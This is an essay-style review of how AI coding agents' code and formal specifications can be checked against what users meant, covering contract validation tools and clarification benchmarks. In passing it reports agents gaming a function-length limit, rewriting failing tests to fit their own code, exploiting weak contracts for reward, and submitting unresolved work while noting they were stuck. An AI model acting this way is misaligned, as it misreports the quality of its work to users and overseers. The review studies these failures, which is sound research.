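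Engineers can sometimes avoid having to define a difficult concept in one part of a system by specifying what the whole system must do. Nobody can write a formula that determines whether a camera image shows a pedestrian, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can still formalize safety for the whole car.

### Readable, pleasant and fair

Harm at least has many clear cases. With a word like "fair", people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the verdict.

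Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two towns and can predict perfectly who will repay. In the northern town 60 applicants would repay, and in the southern town 30 would. One definition of fairness is to lend to exactly those who would repay, which means approving 60% of northerners and 30% of southerners. Another is to approve the same share in each town. If that share is 45%, the lender must turn away at least 15 northerners who would have repaid and lend to at least 15 southerners who won't.

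A programmer could write either definition as a one-line contract, but the lender has to choose between them, and the customers may not accept the choice. A lender who insists on both definitions has an intention that a formal specification can state but that no program can satisfy for these applicants. Wagner and colleagues leave self-contradictory wishes out of their theory and observe that such wishes show up as failures when people try to refine a request. Writing the two definitions side by side would reveal the conflict earlier.

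For "readable", programmers often substitute something they can measure. Suppose a team limits functions to 20 lines, and an agent has written one with 60. The agent can cut it into three pieces and join them up:

```
def report(orders):
    return part3(part2(part1(orders)))
```

Each piece now meets the limit, but a reader has to look in four places to learn what the report contains. The limit probably worked well enough for human programmers, because those who kept functions short usually divided them in sensible places. The agent met the limit without dividing the code sensibly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A substitute that matches human judgment in ordinary cases may stop matching it once a capable system optimizes for the substitute.

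How much is lost depends on how the team uses the number. If a long function only prompts a person to look at it, the agent gains little by splitting it, and the number is still informative. If the number decides whether the code is accepted, it replaces the judgment it was supposed to represent.

A team could instead specify the judges, for example by requiring that two maintainers approve the code. That is a definite criterion, though another pair might decide differently. A team could also train a model to predict what maintainers find readable and require

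```
assert readability_score(code) > 0.8
```

The line is as formal as any contract for a sorting function. But the team has to keep testing whether the score matches human readers' judgments, because an agent that works to raise the score may find hard-to-read code that still scores well.

A further difficulty with "pleasant to use" is that only the user can judge it, and they may have no opinion before trying the program.

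### Following a rule

Learning a criterion from people's judgments has another limit. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data about human preferences, even in unlimited amounts, fit more than one account of what people want. Philosophers discuss a more general version of this problem, which would apply to every specification.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If following a rule means interpreting it, then any action at all can agree with the rule under some interpretation. Saul Kripke gave the problem an arithmetical form in 1982, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called "quus":

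```
def quus(x, y):
    return x + y if x < 57 and y < 57 else 5
```

Now the person has to work out 68 + 57. If "plus" has always meant addition, the answer is 125, and if it has always meant quus, the answer is 5. Kripke's skeptic asks what fact about the person's past makes 125 the right answer.

More examples won't answer the skeptic, just as more tests could not exclude every lookup table. Instructions don't help either. If the person was taught to put two piles of marbles together and count them, the skeptic can give "count" a deviant reading that changes at 57. The contract `assert out == x + y` fails too, because it contains the symbol in dispute. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) explains one of Kripke's reasons for denying that a disposition to answer 125 is enough, which is that meaning addition by "plus" settles the right answer in endlessly many cases. The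 same is true of any word, so the meaning of "horse" settles whether it would apply to an animal on Alpha Centauri.

The behavior of a computer that performs the addition can't be its own standard of correctness, because computers break. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Kripke observes that a slipping gear is a malfunction only because the designer intended something else. A designer with unusual intentions might have wanted the gear to slip.

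Turner uses this point to explain what a specification is. The definition of a greatest common divisor is, on its own, just mathematics. It becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over a program, so that the program has to change if the two do not match. Someone who finds an unfamiliar program and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors can use the same definition as a theory, and then a mismatch means the theory was wrong. The formula is the same in both cases, so its content cannot determine which role it has. An agent that rewrites a failing test to match its own code has, in Turner's terms, treated a specification as a theory.

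The encyclopedia entry draws on the philosopher David Pears to explain where a specification gets its authority. On this view, the intention shows in what people do: they check the program against the definition and can justify their verdict by pointing to it. A private thought in the designer's head could not supply that authority, because the skeptic can reinterpret that as well.

This resembles Wittgenstein's own response, which *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarizes as an appeal to custom, training and agreement. A child who answers 5 to 68 + 57 is corrected, and 125 is right because a community of people who add does not correct it. A skeptic can still object that nothing guarantees the community will agree tomorrow, but programmers can work without that guarantee.

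The argument gives no reason to prefer prose to logic, since an English sentence, a test and a formula can each be given a deviant reading. If anything, the use of "+" is among the most stable practices people have, and few communities correct each other as consistently about the use of "readable".

### Does shared practice include the model?

A language model learned from the written record of these practices but may not take part in them as a person does. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that it doesn't. People decide whether its output is correct and answer for the consequences, and a more capable model would not change this. In that sense, the reply from shared practice applies readily to AI-written code. If an agent writes `quus` for a customer who asked for addition, the code is wrong by the customer's standard, regardless of what happened inside the model.

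It is less clear that a model will extend a rule the way people do. Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model is evaluated only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. In their addition experiments, models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six methods the researchers examined for teaching the general rule raised the length at which accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse.

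Kripke asked what makes 125 the right answer, whereas the experiment measures how often models give the right answer. A person who loses track halfway through a 40-digit sum still means addition. Barman and colleagues reply that such slips should increase gradually instead of appearing suddenly where the training data end. That is a fair reason to suspect that the models learned something narrower than addition, though a practical limit could also make errors appear suddenly. A coding agent usually doesn't need to do the addition itself, because it can write `x + y` and leave the sum to the computer.

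Coding agents also face more than a fixed record, because developers object to what they do, as in the sessions that Tang and colleagues collected. This is the kind of correction the philosophers have in mind. But while a human colleague would normally remember a correction, an agent may not carry it into the next conversation unless somebody writes it into the project's files or a company trains on it.

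Readings like quus usually aren't the problem, because practically nobody means quus by "+" and nobody writes code as if they did. "Remove duplicates" causes more trouble because neither of its readings is deviant and people use the phrase both ways. Shared practice therefore can't settle which reading is right, and only the person who made the request can.

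## How can anyone check that a specification says what was meant?

A verifier can check code against a contract, but it can't check whether the contract says what the user meant. The user could judge that but may not be able to read the contract. Most checks therefore use a stand-in for the user, such as an expected output, the original request or a program that already works, and the stand-in can also be wrong.

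In March 2026, Lahiri argued that the main problem for reliable AI-written code is now turning informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. Test runners and provers could do much of the reviewing that people no longer do, but they need a specification. The models that write code can also write specifications. A small program might need only a few tests on the inputs where a model is most likely to misread the request, while a parser exposed to attackers might justify a full proof.

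The agents in Tang and colleagues' sessions misread intent and also broke many explicit instructions. Checkable specifications would help with the broken instructions too, because a tool could report the violations.

Lahiri lists seven open problems. Nearly all results so far come from small, self-contained functions, and it is unclear what a postcondition should be for a machine learning pipeline or for code that responds to events as they arrive. Most programming also changes existing software, so a specification for "add caching" has to cover the new behavior and fit with everything that should stay the same. Nobody has worked out how best to present formal conditions to users, or how to choose the few that are worth their time. Lahiri considers validation the central bottleneck, and the whole proposal depends on it, because without it the user has an unchecked specification in place of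 unchecked code.

### Scoring a contract with examples

A tester can validate a contract without any code, using only some inputs with known correct outputs. If the contract rejects any of these correct pairs, it is too strong. The tester then alters the outputs, and if the contract accepts an incorrect one, it is too weak. Lahiri measures strength as the share of altered outputs that the contract rejects.

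This method exposed the gap in the Dafny contract for finding the elements that two arrays share, which experts had rated "strong". In Python, the contract comes to:

```
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in out)   # only shared elements
assert len(set(out)) == len(out)             # no repeats
```

For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], which passes. The first line means that being in the result implies being in both arrays. The correction changes "implies" to "if and only if", which adds the reverse condition:

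```
assert all(x in out for x in a if x in b)    # every shared element
```

Here is how the two versions treat four altered outputs:

| Altered output | Original contract | Corrected contract |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |

The original scores 50% and the corrected version 100%. But if the tester had only added numbers to the output, as in the first two rows, the original would also have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and models make. A score below 100% does not always mean the specification is at fault. For example, both versions accept [3, 2], which is wrong only if the user cares about order.

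The same evaluation found three contracts that experts had mislabeled and two with copying errors. Finding them did not take many examples, but harder tasks require more. When Agarwal and colleagues tested contracts for programming-contest problems in *Verus-SpecGym*, fewer contracts passed as they added tests. Some of the most useful tests were "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs, which exposed faulty contracts that the contest's official tests had missed. A language model that judged the contracts by reading them missed 26% of the faults that the tests caught.

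### Testing a contract before writing the code

In April 2026, Feng and colleagues described LeetProof, a system that produces verified programs in Lean and uses this kind of scoring. A model drafts a contract along with about ten test cases, and a second model reviews the draft. For each test case, the system then checks that the precondition allows the input, that the postcondition accepts the expected output, and that it accepts no other output. For the last check, it tries random outputs and small changes to the expected one. The system writes code only after the contract passes.

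The last check catches the gap in the draft contract for rotated sorted lists. The system finds that the draft accepts both "true" and "false" for [1, 2, 3], and sends it back.

On 188 tasks from VERINA, the reviewing model missed seven faulty contracts, and the tests caught two of them. Of the remaining five, three were wrong and two were stricter than the task required. The tests missed the three wrong contracts because the model's own test cases happened to fit them. One, for instance, applied a limit on the input to the output as well, and no test contradicted this.

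Feng and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. Their check for other outputs assumes that each input has only one correct answer, so it would reject a good contract for a task that allows several. This assumption also encourages needlessly strict contracts, because a contract can satisfy it by, for example, including a tie-breaking rule that nobody requested.

The tests are fast, though. They found 13 faults among VERINA's reference contracts in nine minutes, whereas comparing contracts with the help of an AI prover took about eight hours. They also found 18 in CLEVER, but Sosso and colleagues later reported arguable errors in 80 of its contracts, so the tests probably missed most of the errors.

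### Translating the contract back into English

Someone who can't read a contract might still understand an English description of it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two models to check a contract against the original request. The first model receives only the contract and writes an English description of what it guarantees. The second compares that description with the request to determine whether they mean the same thing.

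In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The contract's postcondition was:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, the range on the left excludes its end position. The first model therefore described `c` as containing every element except the last, and the second model detected the mismatch with the request, which was to remove the first element.

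Hiding the request from the first model matters because a model that has just seen "remove the front element" tends to read that meaning into the contract. When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the request, the share of faulty items the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language.

They compared claimcheck with a single model that saw the request and the contract together, along with the same advice on what to look for. The Dafny items are contracts for small programs, and the Lean items are statements of competition mathematics problems:

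| Test | Faulty items caught | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single model | 92.3% | 14.4% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 94.5% | 8.3% |
| Lean, single model | 95.9% | about 30% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 88.4% | about 13% |

On Lean, claimcheck avoided many false alarms but missed more faults. Socket's *claimcheck* reports 96.3% accuracy in an earlier trial on 36 items. Only eight of the items were faulty, so a tool that accepted everything would have scored 78%.

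How useful these rates are depends on how many contracts are faulty to begin with. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 Dafny contracts are faulty. Claimcheck would catch about 95 of them and reject about 75 good ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. But fewer than 1% of the roughly 830 contracts it accepted would be faulty, compared with 10% before the check. A developer might well accept that many false warnings for a payment system but find them tiresome for a weekend project.

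The real rates may be worse, because Amster and colleagues used faults that people or scripts had introduced deliberately, in contracts short enough to take in at once. The separation may also become unnecessary. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge they tried, a version of claimcheck that also showed the contract to the second model scored at most one point higher than a single model given good advice.

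### Comparing code, contract and description

An older system, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), adds the code to the comparison by checking that a program, its contract and a short description all agree. Dafny proves that the code meets the contract. In each of the other five checks, GPT-4 generates a new version of one of the three from another alone, and the system compares the result with the original.

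Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its contract requires only that no number in the list is larger than the result. Correct code passes verification, but so would code that returns a billion for [1, 2, 3]. When GPT-4 writes a new contract from the description, it will probably also require the result to be in the list. If it does, Dafny can't prove the two contracts equivalent, and the system rejects the program.

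Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and 240 altered versions that Dafny alone would have accepted. Clover rejected every altered version. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it ran each check once, and 52 when it could try each check ten times. Many of the correct programs it rejected failed because GPT-4 made Dafny syntax errors, which a newer model would make less often.

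Having three versions (the code, the contract and the description) helps when two of them share a fault. In 60 of the altered programs, the contract and the description were too weak in the same way. Rebuilding the contract from the description a single time exposed the fault in only 44 of them, and checks that involved the code caught the other 16.

However, no altered program had the same fault in all three versions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case that the code, the contract and the description all miss. They expected this to be rare and had not seen it in their experiments. But they had written and checked the correct programs by hand, so the problem was unlikely to appear there.

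### How well models write contracts

These checks matter less if models seldom write faulty contracts. In experiments by Endres and colleagues with GPT-4 and other models of its time, postconditions written by models caught about one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. According to Lahiri, Daikon, a well-known older tool, had missed some of these bugs. Daikon infers conditions from what a program does when it runs, so it can easily treat a bug as intended behavior.

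Results from 2026 vary widely with the task. By its developers' count, LeetProof had a 97.4% success rate on VERINA, with five faults remaining. Agarwal and colleagues tested models on the 581 contest problems in *Verus-SpecGym*. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a contract that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. The contest problems are harder, and the hacks make their tests stricter. Models often failed to write a correct contract for a problem they could solve in code. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates have probably risen.

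Open models did much worse with TLA+, a language for describing how the parts of a system interact over time. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 of them on 26 specifications each. With the best prompting method, 8.6% of the attempts passed an automatic checker. A specification that passes can still describe the wrong system.

Most of these tasks are short and self-contained, so they don't address Lahiri's concern about real software. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) partly addresses it with 420 tasks from 121 real Python and Java projects. It scores a postcondition partly by whether the postcondition distinguishes correct code from defective code.

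A model can also write both good and bad contracts for the same task. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made separate attempts that produced one postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. Dafny verified the code against all three, and only the tests showed which contracts were wrong. The paper's system therefore also runs negative tests, which assert something false about the result. If Dafny proves one, the system prompts the model to try again.

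### When the mistakes agree

All these methods look for disagreement, whether between a contract and a test or between a description and a request. A disagreement shows that at least one of the two is wrong or that the request is ambiguous. Agreement is good evidence only if the two were unlikely to share the same mistake.

Models repeat the same mistakes surprisingly often. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 contracts for a function that returns the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is none. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1, counting from zero. Eight of the contracts wrongly allowed -1 for any list, and only five were correct. Choosing the most common contract would have selected the faulty one, which would have passed a program that returned -1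 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3].

To make such coincidences rarer, Dai and colleagues have the model write the contract in two notations designed so that the same formula is structured differently in each. The system accepts a contract only if a solver proves that versions in the two notations are equivalent. With Qwen3.6-Flash in reasoning mode, 81% of the contracts the system accepted for HumanEval tasks passed the researchers' tests, compared with 70% of those chosen by voting. But across all the models they tried, the system accepted a contract for only 30% of the tasks, compared with 73% for voting.

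Changing the notation removed only some of the shared mistakes. When two contracts for a HumanEval task were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they used the same notation and 22% of the time if they used different ones. On contest problems, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. It makes sense that some shared mistakes remained, because the model reads the same English request whichever notation it writes in.

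Disagreement between contracts can still reveal an ambiguity in the request. Another HumanEval task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. When the word to look for was empty, contracts in one notation mostly required "true" and contracts in the other mostly required "false". The task description doesn't cover that case, and Dai and colleagues would have missed the ambiguity if they had taken a vote within only one notation.

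The risk is greatest when one model writes the code, the tests and the contract. Suppose a model writes each of these separately, and 99% of the time it interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number. If the user wants repeated numbers removed entirely, all three will agree on the wrong behavior about 97% of the time (0.99³). In practice the figure may be higher, because the model usually sees its code while it writes the tests.

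Seeing faulty code can lead a model to write a bad contract even when the requirement is clear. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a requirement and a C program and asked for a contract to check the program against the requirement. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, but the models weren't told which. Some of the contracts let wrong programs pass, either because they were too weak to detect the bug or because they copied the wrong behavior from the code. Wang and colleagues also had a model work out the conditions from the requirement before it saw the code, but this did not fully solve the problem.

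A second agent helps only if it doesn't share the first one's misunderstanding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that the second agent can pick up the misunderstanding by reading the first one's code, tests or explanations. Even if it reads none of them, it may misread the request the same way if both agents run on the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about code review. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, both will miss only 1%, but if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. A reviewing agent that has only the code can't compare it with what the programmer intended.

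### Does the checking ever end?

A skeptic can object that every check relies on another statement that nobody has validated. Tests can validate a contract, but somebody has to validate the tests' expected outputs. If a model checks those outputs against a description, somebody has to validate the description.

This objection is less serious because some statements are easier to judge than the ones before them. A user who can't read Dafny can still see that turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] is not what they wanted. The chain can stop there, because intent is defined by what the user would accept. *AuXSpec* (2026) uses a similar idea by requiring a model that reviews a contract to support each complaint with actual values, such as an output that the contract accepts but the problem rules out. Someone who understands the problem can then judge the complaint without trusting the model.

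Comparing two statements can also reveal errors in them, even if neither has been validated. Comparing 3DGen's descriptions with Wireshark did this, although nobody knew at the start which was right. Two faulty statements pass such a comparison only if their faults match. But an agent rewarded for passing the check can make the faults match, much as the models Tan trained learned to exploit weak contracts.

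The objection is right that a person has to make the final judgment. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, writes that even when proofs are checked automatically, a person still has to check the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. That is much less to read than a whole proof, but it is also the part where a small mistake changes the meaning.

People don't always judge that part consistently, either. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which a model judges how well a specification matches existing code. An expert found 93 of the model's 120 verdicts on one specification correct, and 109 of 120 after the method revised the specification. But when five specialists assessed 24 of the problems it reported, they often disagreed about which were valid.

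Approving one example also doesn't validate a contract for other inputs. A list without repeats can't reveal a misreading of "remove duplicates". If the code, the tests and the contract all wrongly keep one copy of each repeated value, a tool that looks for examples where they disagree won't find one that exposes the mistake.

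## How much of the missing intent can be recovered by asking?

One question to the user could expose a misreading that the code, the tests and the contract all share. If the request is to remove duplicates, "What do you mean by duplicates?" leaves the user to work out what is ambiguous. "Should [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] become [1, 2, 3, 4]?" is much easier to answer. Finding such a question is hard for a coding system when nobody has pointed out the ambiguity.

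### Finding the case to ask about

A system can write several candidate programs and run them all on the same inputs. If their outputs differ for an input, either one of the programs has a bug or the request didn't specify what should happen, and the system can show the user that case.

Suppose the secretary of a club asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of names. It could keep one copy of a repeated name or remove the name entirely. It could keep the original order or sort the names, and it could treat "Ann" and "ann" as different names or as the same one. That makes eight possible readings, and three yes/no questions can separate them:

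```
f(["Bo", "Bo"]) == ["Bo"]              # keep one copy?
f(["Bo", "Ann"]) == ["Bo", "Ann"]      # keep the original order?
f(["Ann", "ann"]) == ["Ann", "ann"]    # treat these as different names?
```

Each line is true under four of the readings and false under the other four, so the answers reduce eight readings to four, then two, then one. If the readings are equally likely, a yes/no answer can at best halve them. Two answers have only four combinations, so they could not distinguish all eight readings.

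Asking about a badly chosen case can reveal nothing, as with ["Ann", "Bo"], which every reading leaves unchanged. If the system asks whether ["Bo", "Ann", "Bo"] should become ["Bo", "Ann"], a "yes" leaves two readings and a "no" leaves six. Having the secretary type the correct result for that list would be better, because the possible results ["Bo", "Ann"], ["Ann", "Bo"] and ["Ann"] leave two, two and four readings respectively.

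The system can only ask about interpretations that appear among the candidate programs it generates. If each candidate has a 1% chance of removing every copy of a repeated name, that interpretation will appear about 5% of the time in a set of five candidates and about 63% of the time in a set of 100. So if the model strongly favors the wrong interpretation, the system will often fail to ask the question that would reveal the mistake.

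### TiCoder

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a system that chooses its questions this way. A model writes candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It scores each test by counting the candidates that pass and the candidates that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test that every candidate passes scores 0. The user sees the test with the highest score and says whether it is right, wrong or about an input that the function needn't handle. TiCoder then discards the candidates that contradict the answer and can ask again.

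One MBPP problem is to write a function that checks whether a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might ask the user whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The correct answer is no, because the hidden tests require exactly two sequences, but few people would guess that from the description.

Fifteen programmers tried TiCoder on three small tasks. For each task, they looked for a correct program among up to five suggestions, most of which had bugs. They judged the suggestions correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they first answered its yes/no questions about two tests. With the questions, they also reported less mental effort and did not take significantly longer. Nine of the 15 came from academia, although Lahiri calls the participants professional developers.

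In another version of TiCoder, the participants typed the expected outputs themselves. They were right only 64% of the time, not significantly better than without TiCoder, even though typing the outputs should have given the system more information. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as a suggested answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to type the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip questions.

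The study doesn't show that questions reveal intent people have left out. The researchers told participants what the program should do, in wording more precise than MBPP's, and chose tests that would eliminate at least one faulty suggestion. Participants therefore had an easier job than a user with an unclear request, and those who answered correctly had fewer programs left to compare.

In a larger experiment, the researchers used each problem's reference solution, instead of a user, to answer the questions. GPT-4-turbo's top suggestion for MBPP problems was correct 69.8% of the time without questions, 80.7% after one yes/no answer and only 83.1% after five. For about 13% of the problems, none of the model's 100 candidates was correct, so no question could have identified a correct one. Codex, an older model, had gained more in an earlier experiment by Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, reported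 in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. Its success rate on MBPP rose from 48.4% to 70.5% after one question and 85.5% after up to five.

### Questions for a client

These problems are short functions, so a few test cases can cover most of what is unclear. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether agents could build complete software projects by asking questions about what was unclear. The benchmark, released in October, has 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements, including some that clients had only implied, from the original requests and conversations, and two reviewers checked the results.

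The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It can ask any number of questions of another model that plays the client, and then builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software meets every acceptance test. A separate run of the same agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wanted. There are 512 of these questions, and a partly correct answer earns half a point. Keeping the runs separate prevents these questions from giving the builder hints.

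| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With only 100 tasks, the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 76%, and Opus 5's from 53% to 72%.

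To measure how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna without a client and with the complete requirements:

| Information available to GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed | Individual requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Request and files only | 6% | 37.5% |
| Request, files and answers to its questions | 49% | 82.7% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% |

Without a client to ask, the agent met more than a third of the requirements using only the files and its own defaults. But a task has about five requirements, and the agent rarely met all of them. Asking raised the pass rate by 43 points. Some of that gain may come from details that matter more to the tests than to a client, such as the command that starts the program. The benchmark tells agents to ask about these details. Without an answer they have to guess, as models had to guess the name of Pylint's helper function.

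The next 26 points come from requirements that the agent didn't ask about or didn't piece together from the replies. The nine models could ask any number of questions, but by the end of a typical conversation they had learned the full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, so asking could have recovered more. In the remaining 25% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna had the complete requirements and still failed, so better questions would not have helped. GLM-5.3 Flash had similar results, with 5%, 39% and 71%.

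Agents also misunderstood things that the client had fully explained. When questioned about those requirements, the models gave wrong answers 3% to 6% of the time and incomplete ones another 2% to 15%. In other cases an agent understood a requirement but didn't implement it. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that one program should report an error for malformed data and return empty results for an empty history. In outline, its code began with

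```
history = list(data)
```

The test supplied an empty dictionary, which is malformed data. Python's `list` turned it into an empty list, which is a valid history, so the program returned empty results instead of an error.

The simulated client was easier to work with than a real one because it knew every requirement from the start and was always available. Many of its draft replies were wrong, though, and a supervising model had to send some back. The benchmark also uses the original client's final decision when the client had changed course, and it leaves out design work that tests can't judge objectively. The simulation was harder in one way, because the client answered only what the agent asked, while a real client might have mentioned something else. On balance, a pass rate of 49% is probably optimistic for projects whose clients are still deciding what they want.

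### Noticing that a question is needed

SWE-Clar instructs agents to clarify the request. An ordinary user may not think to give that instruction, so the agent has to notice for itself that something is missing.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified. The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. The researchers then gave agents either a full or a shortened description and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the shortened descriptions and asked unnecessary questions for 8% of the full ones. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either prompt. With the stronger prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every description, full or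 shortened. Only the Sonnet models could distinguish full from shortened descriptions fairly well.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested newer models on 300 tasks. Each task has three to five gaps, which may be missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. Agents can ask a simulated person about them, and they can't pass without resolving every gap. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved within three attempts:

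| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, must ask | Code changes, full information | Code changes, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops are larger than ordinary omissions would cause, because the researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching. The models often guessed anyway. The two GPT models asked about no more than 27% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work without resolving the problem.

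An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the relevance of its questions. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that covers 80% of the gaps with 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding relevant questions and slightly penalizing irrelevant or repeated ones. The model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with code. Models may therefore ask too little partly because training rewards them as much for guessing correctly as for asking a careful question.

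Other benchmarks tell agents that they should or may ask, so they reveal less about whether agents identify gaps and ask about them unprompted. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) instructed every model to seek clarification. GPT-5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing conditions, each after an average of 1.5 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64%. It needed an average of 2.4 turns for each because it tended to ask about one detail and identify the next only after getting an answer.

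Agents can also uncover most of the hidden requirements by asking and still fail most of the tests. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang et al., 2026) had agents rebuild 480 open-source projects from short requests and allowed up to 16 questions for each. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 70%, but they passed only 37% and 38% of the test cases. On a set of 50 smaller projects, the researchers added the full record of questions and answers to the request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with a complete, well-organized specification. Answers scattered through a conversation are harder to use than a single document, which may also explain some of the 26-point gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's results in SWE-Clar.

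### Listing assumptions instead

An agent can also write the code first and then tell the user what it assumed. Fable 5 did this when it added notes about Redis to the caches it wrote. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists such assumptions systematically. The user can confirm or change each assumption, and when one changes, the tool rewrites only the code that depends on it.

One of Wu's examples is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. For the list [2, 5, 8] and the target 13, the generated code returns [1, 2], the positions of the two numbers, instead of [5, 8]. If no pair exists, it returns an empty list instead of reporting an error. A user reading the list of assumptions could object to either choice without having anticipated it. The user also doesn't have to wait for questions, because the code is already written.

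The list is useful only if it is accurate and somebody reads it. The benchmark has 676 assumptions for 180 short programs, nearly four per program. The best combination of open models scored 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and spurious assumptions. The true score could be lower, because GPT-4o produced the reference list and may have missed some assumptions. Two developers checked the entries for 30 of the programs, but missing assumptions are harder to notice than errors in the listed ones.

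The length of the list is a more serious problem. If assumptions were as common in larger programs, 1,000 lines of code would have about 350. A user given such a list would probably confirm everything, including the assumption that passwords may be stored with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can easily defeat. The tool color-codes each assumption by severity, which should help. But the severity ratings come from a model that wasn't told this firm's printed tables use 1.6 kilometers to the mile.

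### The cost of interrupting

A question also takes up the user's time and attention. Suppose an interruption takes two minutes, and a wrong guess takes an hour to discover and repair. Asking is then worthwhile if the guess has more than a one in 30 chance of being wrong. It makes sense to ask when the default is right 90% of the time, but not when it is right 99% of the time. If a wrong guess would send private pages to strangers, even a very small chance of error justifies asking.

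The agent has to estimate how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. It is likely to be most confident about the defaults that lead it to miss unusual wishes. People who know their request is unusual can help by saying so.

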